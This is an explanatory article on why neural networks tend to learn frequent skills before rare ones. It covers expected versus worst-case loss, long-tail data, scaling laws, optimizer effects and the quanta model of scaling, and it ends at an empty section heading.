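# Frequency-ordered learning: how often a skill matters to the loss, and whether a network acquires it

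## Expected loss and the claim that frequent things are learned first

Frequency-ordered learning is the tendency of a neural network to learn common skills before rare ones and, under some conditions, never to learn the rare ones. This happens at least partly because training minimises the average error over a large set of examples, so each situation is weighted by how often it occurs. A situation that appears in one example in a thousand gets only a thousandth of the weight. Researchers have studied the effect mostly in language models, where it is relevant to why larger models can do things that smaller ones cannot, and to what a model with a low average error may still get wrong.

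A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model, for example, takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A loss function turns each output into a single number, which is larger when the output is worse. Gradient descent computes the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many thousands of times.

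### The average and the worst case

Suppose the training examples fall into kinds, and kind k makes up a share pₖ of them. Write ℓₖ(θ) for the average loss on kind k of a network with parameters θ. The expected loss is then

L(θ) = Σₖ pₖ ℓₖ(θ),

where the shares pₖ add up to 1. Any division into kinds that do not overlap gives the same L. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, start from the finest division, a plain average over single tokens in their contexts; putting together the tokens that belong together brings back the shares. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, use the sum directly for a network that has to solve many tasks at once, with the frequency of each task as its weight.

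The shares do not depend on θ, so the gradient inherits them unchanged:

∇L(θ) = Σₖ pₖ ∇ℓₖ(θ).

A kind of example that makes up a thousandth of the data contributes a thousandth of its own gradient to the total. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) similarly say that the expected update from a single fact is proportional to its probability in the training text. Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, so these proportions hold only on average. With batches of 100, a kind with share 0.001 is missing from about nine batches in ten, and when it does appear it fills at least a hundredth of the batch, ten times its share. Badhe and colleagues describe such updates as sparse and highly variable, and note that later updates from common data often overwrite them.

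Each kind's contribution to the gradient depends on ∇ℓₖ as well as the weight pₖ. Because ∇ℓₖ shrinks as the network masters kind k, the common kinds stop dominating the sum once the network handles them well, and the network can then learn rarer kinds.

An example shows how the weighting affects the final score. A network controls the heating and vents of a greenhouse. Its training data is 90% mild days, 9.9% hot days and 0.1% frost days, and a failure on any day gives a loss of 1.

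| Days the controller handles | Expected loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| mild | 0.1 | 1 |
| mild and hot | 0.001 | 1 |
| mild and frost | 0.099 | 1 |
| mild, hot and frost | 0 | 0 |

Worst-case loss is the largest loss on any kind considered, however rare. A controller that handles mild and hot days has removed 99.9% of the expected loss it could remove, but its worst-case loss is unchanged.

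A low expected loss limits the loss on a common kind much more tightly than on a rare one. Losses are never negative here, so no term of the sum can exceed the sum: pₖℓₖ ≤ L, and therefore ℓₖ ≤ L/pₖ. If the expected loss is 0.001, the loss is at most about 0.0011 on mild days and about 0.01 on hot days. On frost the bound is 1, which allows total failure. A low average rules out total failure only for kinds whose share is larger than the average loss. Theorems that infer a system's internal structure from its success in every case therefore need a stronger premise than a low average loss.

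The gap occurs in ordinary image classifiers. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides the data into groups and defines worst-group loss as the largest of the groups' average losses. This is also the highest average loss that any mixture of the groups can give, because the worst mixture puts all its weight on one group. One of the paper's datasets consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds, mostly waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Each combination of bird type and background is a group. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network trained to minimize average loss classified 97.3% of test images correctly, but 60.0% in the worst of the four groups.

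The average loss can also hide damage that a training choice does to rare items. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2024 result that weight decay, a common rule that shrinks a network's parameters during training, disproportionately hurts low-frequency tokens. This damage does not show in the total training loss.

### Long tails and scaling laws

Natural data seem to have a great many rare kinds of case, so rare cases matter more than they would if there were only three kinds. In a Zipf distribution, the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to k^(−s), for some positive exponent s. Word counts in many texts roughly follow this distribution, with s near 1. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of slightly over a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. An exact Zipf law with s = 1 would give "of" half the count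 of "the", which is close to the actual figure, and "and" a third of it, about 23,300, which is well below the actual figure.

In a bar chart of such a distribution over 50,000 words, with the most common word at the left, the first bar is 8.8% of all the text. The bars drop steeply, and the first hundred together hold about 46%. From the thousandth word on, the bars are barely visible. Each of those words accounts for less than one word in 11,000, but the 49,000 of them together make up about a third of the text. They are called the long tail, and together they matter to an average even though no single one matters much.

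Words are the easiest thing to count, but other things in text also vary in frequency. Badhe and colleagues' examples from the tail of language models' training text include rare diseases, local statutes, languages with little text online and historical events that few people now write about. For classification, *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) models each class as a mixture of subpopulations whose frequencies have a long tail. With n training examples, a subpopulation of frequency around 1/n appears about once. A long-tailed mixture has so many of these subpopulations that ignoring them all would raise the error substantially, so a learner may benefit from memorising examples it has seen only once.

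The other regularity that a reader needs is the scaling law. When researchers train a series of networks and increase the scale a, which may be the size of the network, the amount of training data or the number of training steps, the expected loss tends to follow

L(a) = c·a^(−α) + E.

Here E is the loss that remains at any scale, c is a constant, and α is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the reducible part of the loss falls with scale. Huang and colleagues use a version with one term for the number of parameters and one for the amount of data, and quote exponents of about 0.46 and 0.51 from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of language models. With these exponents, using ten times as many parameters divides the parameter term by about 2.9, and using ten times as much data divides the data term by about 3.2.

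A scaling law describes the total loss but not how the loss on each kind of case changes. If the reducible loss halves, the loss on every kind of case may have halved, or the network may have mastered the kinds that accounted for half of the loss and made no progress on the others. The curve for L is the same either way. When people say that networks learn frequent things first, they mean that the second possibility is closer to the truth and that frequency determines which kinds the network learns next.

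### Three claims under one slogan

That sentence covers three different claims, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for the others.

Claim A is about time within one training run: other things being equal, the network acquires the more frequent skill at an earlier step.

Claim B is about a series of networks, each larger or trained on more data than the one before. Each network has the skills of the previous one and some new ones, with the most frequent skills acquired first. The quanta hypothesis in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a strong form of this claim.

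Claim C is that, among all networks of a given size, the one with the lowest expected loss has the frequent skills and lacks the rare ones. It does not cover whether or how training will find that network.

In the greenhouse, claim A can hold even when claim C does not apply. Suppose the controller has room for all three skills, with a separate parameter for each, and its squared error starts out equal on every kind of day. Under gradient descent, the time to halve the error on a kind of day is then proportional to 1/pₖ, so frost takes 900 times as long as mild days and claim A holds strictly. But the best solution handles frost too, so no skill is left out. Anyone who stopped the training early would see a controller that fails on frost and might wrongly conclude that it was too small.

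Now take a controller with room for only two skills. It does best by handling mild and hot days, which gives an expected loss of 0.001, in line with claim C. Suppose that hot days need only a simple rule (open the vents), while the right setting on a mild day depends on a combination of several readings, none of which is useful alone. Mild days are nine times as common, but gradient descent may still find the hot-day rule long before the mild-day one, in which case claim A fails even though claim C holds.

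Claim B can hold where claim C does not apply. In their account of growing datasets, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a skill once the training set contains some threshold number of examples that call for it. If the threshold is 100, the controller needs about 111 days of training data to learn mild weather, about 1,010 to learn hot days and 100,000 to learn frost. It learns the skills in order of frequency as the dataset grows, even though it may have had room for all of them from the start.

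When network size varies instead of the amount of data, B can fail where C holds if skills take up different amounts of room. Suppose skill X helps on 0.55 of the examples and needs two units of room, while Y helps on 0.35, Z helps on 0.10, and Y and Z need one unit each. A network with two units does best with X alone, for an expected loss of 0.45 against 0.55 with Y and Z. It has the most frequent skill and leaves out the others, consistent with claim C. But the best network with one unit has Y, since X does not fit. Growing from one unit to two therefore replaces Y with X, whereas under claim B it should add a skill. Michaud and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every skill needs the same number of parameters.

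These differences matter when interpreting evidence from real networks. For example, *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports evidence for claim A. It found that the embeddings of the 100 most frequent words, which are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent them, settled markedly earlier in training than those of the next 100. But the most common words are also mostly grammatical ones, and the two properties go together so closely that we can't tell from the data which is responsible.

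Claim C holds only if something limits what the network can fit. Sagawa and colleagues trained a bird classifier with and without such a limit, using the same data and objective. With default settings, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so its 60.0% accuracy on new images was a failure to generalise from examples it had fitted. They then raised the penalty on large parameters by four orders of magnitude, which stopped the network from fitting everything. Average training accuracy was still 97.6%, but accuracy in the worst group fell to 35.7%, so the network gave up a rare group only under the limit.

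Training a network on more data tests whether it is too small to learn a skill or just hasn't learned it yet. Huang and colleagues build their definitions on this test. If a smaller network would match a larger one's loss given unlimited data, the larger network's advantage was efficiency; if the smaller network would still fall short, closing the gap requires more parameters. Few experiments can train long enough to complete the test, so many reports of missing rare skills leave open whether A or C is the cause.

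### How often a thing occurs and how much it matters to the loss

All three claims use frequency as a proxy for a skill's effect on the expected loss, which is what gradient descent responds to. For a single skill, that effect is its use frequency (the share of examples on which it helps) multiplied by its gain on those examples. This product is called utility, and Huang and colleagues turn it into an exact ranking rule for a simple class of networks. If the loss from failing on frost rises from 1 to 200 and the frequency of frost stays the same, frost contributes 0.2 to the expected loss, while hot days still contribute 0.099. A controller with room for two skills then does best with mild days and frost. Michaud and colleagues can order skills by frequency alone because every skill has the same gain in the main version of their model.

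Conversely, something can be frequent without offering any further reduction in loss. A language model may often see the results of coin tosses in text, but once it has learned to give heads and tails equal odds, no skill will lower its loss on them any further. A milder version of this is common in ordinary text. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, but those tokens hardly contributed to the mean. Tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits dominated it, meaning that the model had given them probabilities between about 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000. No model could remove all of that loss, so it doesn't measure what remains to be learned, but the result does show that token counts reveal little about where the loss is.

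How often a skill is used can differ from how often any one word appears. One skill that Michaud and colleagues extracted from the smallest Pythia model is continuing a numerical sequence. The numbers it predicts differ from one example to the next, and each may be rare in the corpus, but the model uses the same skill for all of them. The model may therefore learn to predict a rare token early and well if the token depends on a common skill.

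Finally, the gain is measured in training loss, whatever is at stake outside training. The usual loss for a language model depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a wrong dose in a prescription and a wrong street name add the same loss if the right answers had the same probability. In the greenhouse, one night of frost may kill the whole crop, but if failure on that night adds a loss of 1, it makes up a thousandth of the total unless whoever sets up the training raises its weight or its share of the examples.

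## What sets the order in which skills are learned during training

For a model with a single layer of adjustable weights, a short calculation confirms claim A, that the model learns more frequent skills first within a training run. It also gives how far into training each skill is learned. Adding layers or changing the optimizer greatly changes these times and sometimes changes the order.

### A single layer of weights

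The model receives a list of features xᵢ and outputs the sum of sᵢxᵢ, where sᵢ is the strength it has learned for feature i. The right answer is the sum of aᵢxᵢ. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, and write λᵢ for the average of xᵢ². If feature i is present in a share pᵢ of the examples, with value +1 or −1 at equal odds, and is 0 in the rest, then λᵢ = pᵢ. The expected squared error, halved for convenience, splits into one term per feature:

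L = ½ Σᵢ λᵢ(aᵢ − sᵢ)².

Let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each step of gradient descent, and let t count the steps. For small η, each strength changes at the rate ηλᵢ(aᵢ − sᵢ). If all strengths start at zero, the solution is

sᵢ(t) = aᵢ(1 − exp(−ηλᵢt)),

and feature i reaches half its final strength after ln 2/(ηλᵢ) steps. With η = 1, a feature of frequency 0.1 takes about 7 steps and a feature of frequency 0.001 takes about 693. A hundredfold difference in frequency gives a hundredfold difference in learning time.

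The learning time does not depend on the final strength aᵢ, so two equally common features reach half strength at the same time, even if learning one reduces the loss far more than learning the other.

Raising the learning rate η speeds up learning of the rare features only up to a point. Each step multiplies the remaining gap on feature i by 1 − ηλᵢ, so if ηλᵢ exceeds 2, the strength overshoots by more each time and training diverges. The most common feature has the largest λᵢ, so it limits η for all of them. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, use this calculation to explain why plain gradient descent does badly on text.

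Slow features matter more when they account for more of the loss. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) studies a model that predicts the next word from the current word alone, where the λᵢ are exactly the word frequencies. When frequencies follow Zipf's law with exponent 1, the number of steps needed to reduce the reducible loss to a fraction ε of its starting value grows as d^(1−ε), where d is the vocabulary size. Reaching a tenth of the starting value therefore takes about eight times as many steps when the vocabulary is ten times larger. When frequencies fall off more steeply, the number of steps stops depending on d, because a few common words account for most of the loss.

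### Two layers and a series of plateaus

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case of two layers of weights with no nonlinearity between them. Such a network can compute nothing that a single layer can't, but it learns along a different curve. They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and of equal variance, which lets them break the training data into separate modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together across the data. Write u for the strength the network has learned for one mode, which is the product of a weight in the first layer and a weight in the second. With τ = 1/η and equal starting weights in the two layers,

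τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The factor u is new, and it comes from the fact that the gradient for each layer is proportional to the weight in the other. When both weights are close to zero, both gradients are too, and almost nothing happens. As the weights grow, the gradients grow with them, until u approaches s and the curve flattens out. Starting from a small value u₀, the solution is a sigmoid:

u(t) = s·exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀).

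With u₀ at one millionth, the formula gives these times, in units of τ:

| Mode | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| two layers, s = 1 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| two layers, s = 0.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| two layers, s = 0.25 | 20.5 | 24.9 | 29.3 |
| one layer, any s | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The mode with s = 0.5 begins to rise only after the strongest mode has nearly finished. Between times 8 and 11 no mode moves much, so the loss stays almost flat before dropping again. Because the modes rise one after another, training passes through a series of plateaus. Each plateau lies close to a saddle point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. Saxe and colleagues note that every point of zero gradient is a saddle except the solution that holds the N strongest modes, where N is the number of hidden units. If there are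 fewer hidden units than modes, the network ends up without the weakest modes, so claim C also holds for these networks.

The last row of the table seems to contradict the hundredfold gap derived above because it assumes inputs of equal variance. All λᵢ are then equal, so a single layer learns all modes at the same speed. If the inputs differ in frequency, the same algebra for two layers gives τ du/dt = 2λu(a − u), and the time to rise is roughly proportional to 1/(λa). With two layers, the gain therefore affects the order of learning, but that order does not exactly match the order of either frequency or utility. For example, a feature with frequency 0.1 and strength 1 rises earlier than one with frequency 0.02 and strength 4, although the second removes more than three times as much squared error.

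Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) later applied their theory to how children learn concepts. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, they trained networks to predict the properties of living things. Broad distinctions, such as animal versus plant, have stronger modes than narrower ones, such as bird versus fish, so the network learns them first. The researchers also worked out that whether a network learns a category from noisy data depends on the number of items in the category multiplied by the number of properties those items share, so 20 items with 80 shared properties do as well as 40 items with 40. If this product is below a threshold that depends on the size of the dataset and the noise, the network does not learn the category.

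These results are exact only for linear networks. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in a network with a nonlinear hidden layer, but warned that the match probably depends on the problem. *Position* (2025) describes a model in which each skill has its own pair of multiplied weights. After being calibrated on the first skill, the model closely predicted when a two-layer nonlinear network would learn each of the others, with more frequent skills learned first. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has yet proved that deeper networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training.

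### Difficulty and prerequisites

Skills can also differ in how hard they are to find and in what the network must know first. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects in *Physics of Skill Learning* using parity tasks, which ask whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. No single bit gives any information about the answer, and learning becomes exponentially slower as the number of relevant bits grows.

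In one experiment, a small network was trained on three equally frequent parities at once. Two used two bits each (bits 1 and 2, bits 3 and 4), and the third used all four of those bits. The network learned the two short parities first and began on the long one as soon as it had finished them. The long parity might have come later simply because four bits are harder than two, so in a control run it used bits 5 to 8 instead. The network then took much longer to learn it. So four bits are harder than two at the same frequency, and having already learned the two short parities makes the long one much easier.

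Strong enough prerequisites can make a network learn rarer skills before more frequent ones. In one simulation, skill 3 was the most frequent and skill 1 the rarest, but skill 3 depended on skill 2, and skill 2 on skill 1. The network learned them in the order 1, 2, 3. Because the simulation had these dependencies built in, it doesn't show how common such chains are in real data.

### The optimizer

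People usually train language models with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so a parameter with tiny gradients moves about as far per step as one with large gradients. In proofs, researchers replace Adam with a simplified version called sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount.

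If each skill has its own parameter, sign descent removes the effect of frequency, because multiplying a gradient by 0.001 does not change its sign. Kunstner and colleagues tested how far this holds in real networks by training GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia text. They sorted the tokens to be predicted into ten groups by frequency, each about a tenth of the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is plain gradient descent on random batches, made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all ten.

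To check that the imbalance was responsible, the researchers added one to MNIST, a balanced dataset of handwritten digits with ten classes of about 5,000 images each. Gradient descent and Adam both fit the original dataset easily. The researchers then added about 10,000 classes of five images each by copying existing images and stamping a barcode in the corner, so that rare classes made up half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam made progress on both halves. Each step used the whole dataset, so every update included the rare classes. The delay therefore occurs without the sparse and noisy updates that Badhe and colleagues describe, although those updates may add to it.

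They also proved, for a simplified problem, that the loss on class k falls only as 1/(pₖt) under gradient descent but exponentially under sign descent, at a rate that does not depend on pₖ. They note that each input in this problem lines up with its own parameters, which favours sign descent. They also found that gradient descent fits rare and common classes at the same speed if all the examples are nearly orthogonal to one another, so imbalance alone isn't enough to slow it down.

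Later work has mostly confirmed the effect and defined its limits more sharply. Kunstner and Bach showed that when word frequencies follow Zipf's law, the number of steps sign descent needs grows only as the square root of the vocabulary size. They estimate a hundredfold speed-up for commonly used vocabulary sizes. When frequencies fall off more steeply, sign descent scales worse than gradient descent. Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, removed parts of a small language model one by one until it could learn only how often each token occurs, and the gap between the two methods remained. They proved that gradient descent learns rare tokens slowly in this simplest model. A proof for Adam itself, rather than sign descent, is still missing.

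The choice of optimizer may matter less than these experiments suggest. Yadav and colleagues cite Sreckovic and colleagues (2025), who found that carefully tuned SGD can do about as well as Adam when batches are small, and Glentis and colleagues (2026), who attribute much of the gap between the two optimizers to SGD's inability to sustain a high learning rate. Neither result eliminates the frequency ordering, but they mean that slow learning of a rare skill under SGD may partly reflect the training setup.

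Adam does not remove the delay for rare items either, as comparisons with Muon show. Muon is a newer optimizer that evens out the update across the main directions of each weight matrix, while Adam evens it out across individual parameters. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) trained networks on facts whose frequencies followed a power law. Under Muon, accuracy on the rare groups was high after 2,000 steps and close to its ceiling after 5,000, while under Adam a gap between common and rare groups persisted. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) found that Muon does better than Adam on the minority classes of imbalanced data, and that its advantage grows with the imbalance. A possible cause is a difference in how sharply the loss curves under each optimizer. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) measured this curvature during training on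 synthetic text and found that the difference between the two, in normalised units, rose from 0.63 on balanced data to 1.13 on Zipf-distributed data.

### When skills share parameters

Claim A is more than a fact about SGD, because frequency can also matter under sign descent when skills share parameters, as they usually do. Liu and colleagues show this with a loss made of four squared terms, weighted 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. When each term has its own parameter, sign descent reduces all four at the same pace. When every term depends on a mixture of all the parameters, each term starts to fall only once the one before it is close to zero. Plain gradient descent behaves the same way whether or not the terms share parameters.

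Sign descent learns common skills before rare ones because each update depends on the sign of the summed gradients. If the common skill's gradient is much larger, it determines that sign for almost every parameter, and the rare skill has hardly any influence on the update. When the network has nearly mastered the common skill, that skill's gradient shrinks and the rare skill's gradient can determine the signs. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect, and their three models describe it at different levels of detail.

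The Geometry model gives each skill a direction in the space of parameters. A skill's level is how far the network has moved along that direction. Each skill has its own loss, which depends on its level, and the total loss is the sum of these losses weighted by the skills' frequencies. The model does not specify an optimizer. When two skills have directions at right angles, the time to learn the rarer one grows roughly as 1/p₂ under SGD, where p₂ is its frequency. Under sign descent, that time levels off at about twice the time for the common skill, however rare the other is. Adam falls between the two.

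The Resource model drops the individual parameters and treats them as a pool that the skills divide among themselves. If uᵢ is the part of skill i that the network still lacks, then

duᵢ/dt = −c·pᵢuᵢ / (Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ + N₀),

where c is a constant and N₀ stands for movement wasted on noise. As the network masters the common skills, the sum in the denominator shrinks and the rest speed up. The order stays as it was. At any moment uᵢ raised to the power 1/pᵢ is the same for all skills, and the same relation holds under plain gradient descent with a squared loss. When the network has 99% of a skill with frequency 0.9, it has about 40% of a skill with frequency 0.1, under either rule. The two rules differ in how long the network takes to get there. In the Resource model, the time needed to reach a given stage grows in proportion to the number of skills, plus a term for waste.

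The Domino model is the limit in which each skill is far more frequent than the next and no training is wasted. The network learns the skills one after another, each in the same time t₀, so it finishes the n-th skill at time n·t₀. In the greenhouse, a controller that needs one day to learn mild weather would learn hot days by day two and frost by day three. Under plain gradient descent, it would learn frost by day 900. The quanta model of scaling, which the next section covers, assumes the slower timing, with learning time proportional to 1/pₙ.

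The learning times in the paper's experiments are much closer to the Domino model's predictions than to 1/pₙ. When the researchers trained a network with Adam on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other, the rarer task took about twice as long to learn instead of ten times. In another test, a network had to square two numbers, one of which was zero in 99% of the examples. In nearly all of 100 runs, it took at least twice as long to learn the rare number as the common one. When the researchers split the network into two unconnected halves, one for each number, the two times were about equal, which is direct evidence that sharing parameters causes the delay under Adam.

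The result was less clear with 500 parity tasks. For example, if the n-th task has frequency pₙ proportional to n^(−2), learning times proportional to 1/pₙ imply a scaling exponent of 0.5 for training steps, while Domino times imply an exponent of 1. Over a range of frequency distributions, the best settings of Adam tended to give exponents between the two predictions.

All three models describe only how well a network fits its training data, assume that each example calls for exactly one skill, and use losses much simpler in shape than those of real networks. The strict sequence appears only for steep frequency distributions and for the first few skills; otherwise the learning curves overlap. A network that packs many features into few dimensions may learn them in parallel, a case covered in the section on superposition. The choice of optimizer can also break the order: in a noisy simulation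 of the Geometry model with more skills than dimensions, the Lion optimizer learned some rare skills completely and failed on some frequent ones, more or less at random.

### A rule and its exceptions

In the cases so far, a network could add each skill without harming another, unless there were more skills than dimensions. Learning is harder when the common skill gives the wrong answer on the rare cases. Children who already say "went" may start saying "goed" once they have picked up the regular past tense, and only later return to "went". A milder form of this error appears in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. Once the network has separated animals from plants, but not yet birds from fish, it predicts more and more strongly that a salmon can fly, because a canary can. It drops this prediction when it learns the weaker mode that separates birds from fish.

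*The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (Sabatelli, 2026) studies the conflict between a rule and its exceptions in a task with known answers. The input is a number x between 0 and 1, and the rule is sin(2πx). The exceptions are inputs between 0.55 and 0.70, where the correct output is sin(2πx) + 0.8. Sabatelli trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 units on 256 examples, using Adam, for 1,200 passes through the data, and averaged the results over 20 runs. On the exceptions, he measured how far the network's output was above the rule. An offset of 0 means the network is applying the rule, and an offset of 0.8 is correct.

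When 15% of the examples were exceptions, the error on the exceptions first fell by a factor of 1.5 to 2 and then rose several-fold, while the error on regular cases kept falling. The offset fell from about 0.65 to 0.43 and then climbed towards 0.8. Sabatelli then varied the share of exceptions in seven steps from 2.5% to 40%, keeping the number of examples fixed. At 2.5%, or about six examples, the network's offset first rose above 0.5, then dropped by about 0.5 towards the rule, and eventually recovered. The drop shrank steadily as exceptions became more common, and was almost zero at 40%.

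On his reading, the network learns rare exceptions early, loses them as it masters the rule, and then regains them, rather than just learning them late. That would be a problem for claim A. But there is a simpler explanation for the early success. In the exception region the sine averages about −0.7 and the correct answers average about 0.1. A network that has learned nothing and outputs zero everywhere therefore already has an offset from the sine of about 0.7. The apparent early knowledge of the exceptions may be mostly a flat starting curve that happens to pass near them.

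His test of other rules fits this explanation. He kept the exceptions the same and replaced the sine with three other curves. On two of them the offset rose, fell and recovered as before, with a drop of 0.356 in the clearer case. On the third, it barely dropped (0.005). That curve averages about +0.5 in the exception region, so a network that outputs zero starts with an offset of about −0.5. This is on the opposite side of the rule from the exceptions, so the network has no accidental success on them to lose. On the two curves that showed the drop, a network that outputs zero would start with offsets of about 0.7 and 0.9.

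If this is right, the experiment supports claim A more than it seems to. The network fits the rule first and the exceptions last, and in between, it applies the rule to the exceptions more completely the rarer they are. Shifting the exceptions down by 0.8 instead of up would distinguish the two explanations, because a network that outputs zero would then start far from the right answers on the sine curve.

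## The quanta model of scaling laws

Claim B compares networks of different scale, and its best-known form is the quanta model. Michaud and colleagues proposed it in 2023 to reconcile two observations: the average loss falls smoothly as networks grow, yet some individual abilities seem to appear suddenly. They suggested that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, such as a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill, and that a larger network has more of them. They call such a piece a quantum, after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. (Engineers also use "quantization" for storing a network's numbers at low precision, which is unrelated.)

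### From use frequencies to a scaling law

The model starts from three hypotheses:

- QH1: Many prediction problems break down into a list of quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not. The network's loss depends on which ones it has learned.
- QH2: Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which puts them in an order, the Q Sequence. An optimally trained network learns them in that order, so its loss depends only on how many it has learned.
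- QH3: The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law.

Under QH3, the k-th quantum has the use frequency

pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, which makes the frequencies add up to 1. Suppose the loss on an example is a if the network has the quantum that the example calls for, and b if it does not. Under QH2, a network with n quanta has the n most frequent ones, so its expected loss is

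Lₙ = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …).

The sum in the second bracket is the share of examples that require a quantum the network lacks. Approximating the sum with an integral gives n^(−α)/(αζ(α+1)), so the reducible loss Lₙ − a is proportional to n^(−α). The frequency of a single quantum falls with exponent α + 1, but the reducible loss falls only with exponent α, because it depends on the combined frequency of all the quanta the network lacks.

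When α is small, the loss falls very slowly as the network learns more quanta. With α = 0.083, the value given below for the Pythia language models, the thousand most frequent quanta cover about 46% of the examples and the first million cover about 70%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.083), or about 4,200, times as many quanta.

The derivation gives every quantum the same gain, b − a. Michaud and colleagues also consider a case in which rarer quanta have larger gains. Before the network learns quantum k, it can only guess a token by its overall frequency, which gives a loss of −log pₖ; after that, the loss is zero. The result is a power law with an extra term proportional to n^(−α) log n, and they note that the curve approaches a pure power law when n is very large. For small α, n must be extremely large. With α = 0.083 and a million quanta, the curve would still be falling with an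 exponent of only about 0.05, so one cannot infer α from a measured exponent without knowing how the gains vary.

Deriving a scaling law also requires a rule for how many quanta a network learns at a given scale, and the model has a separate rule for each kind of scale.

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C, a network with N parameters has room for about N/C quanta, so the reducible loss falls as N^(−α).

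When the amount of data is the limit, the network learns a quantum only if the training set contains at least τ examples that use it, as in the greenhouse example. Among D examples, about Dpₖ use quantum k. The last quantum learned, n, therefore satisfies Dpₙ = τ, so n grows as (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

The scaling with training steps follows from the 1/pₖ timing of plain gradient descent. If the first quantum takes T steps to learn, the n-th takes T·n^(α+1), so S steps are enough to learn (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) quanta. The loss exponent is again α/(α+1). With α = 0.083, halving the reducible loss takes about 4,200 times as many parameters, or about 8,500 times as much data or as many training steps.

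Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) contains an earlier version of the rule for data, in which a learner acquires a feature as soon as it occurs once in the training set. The chance that a feature of frequency pₖ is still missing after D examples is about exp(−Dpₖ), and summing the losses from missing features gives the same exponent, α/(α+1). The curve follows a power law only on average, and Michaud and colleagues note that it varies a lot. When a feature first appears depends heavily on chance. In the greenhouse, about 37% of 1,000-day datasets contain no frost. The time needed to reach a threshold of 100 examples varies much less, because 100,000 days contain between 80 and 120 frost days about 95% of the time.

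Together, the derivations rely on these assumptions:

| Step | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| From quanta to loss | Each example uses at most one quantum; all quanta have the same gain; there is no end to the list; the network has exactly the n most frequent ones |
| From parameters to quanta | All quanta need the same number of parameters; data and training time are unlimited |
| From data to quanta | The threshold τ is the same for all quanta; the network has enough room and training time |
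| From steps to quanta | Learning time is proportional to 1/pₖ; no quantum depends on another |

### A dataset with the right structure

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built multitask sparse parity, a dataset that combines 500 small parity tasks. Each input has 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 is on, which identifies the task. The other 100 are random, and the answer is the parity of three of them, a different three for each task. The i-th task has a frequency proportional to i^(−1.4), so α = 0.4. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 units for 200,000 steps, using Adam. In a separate experiment, they varied the number of training examples from 10,000 to 5 million.

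The average loss fell roughly as a power law in all three kinds of scale. The loss on any single task stayed flat and then dropped. Networks at larger scale had learned more tasks, roughly from most to least frequent. The results were noisier for network size than for data, possibly because the random starting weights influence which tasks a network learns. The experiment shows that many sudden improvements can add up to a smooth scaling law, but it cannot show that text has the same structure, because the researchers built that structure into the data.

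The exponents also differed from the theory. The predicted exponent for steps was 0.29, and the measured one was about 0.45. One reason is that rare tasks took less time than predicted, with learning time proportional to pₖ^(−0.81) instead of pₖ^(−1). By itself, this would raise the exponent only to about 0.35. The rest may come from the finite number of tasks, since the loss falls faster than a power law as a network runs out of tasks to learn. (The Domino model, in which every skill takes the same time, would give 0.4.)

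The exponent for network size was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. The exponent for data was well above the prediction for small α. The researchers trace this to stopping each run when the average test loss was lowest, before the network had learned some of the rare tasks. When they also counted the tasks that the network learned later, the number learned grew with data about as predicted.

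### Pythia and the gradient clusters

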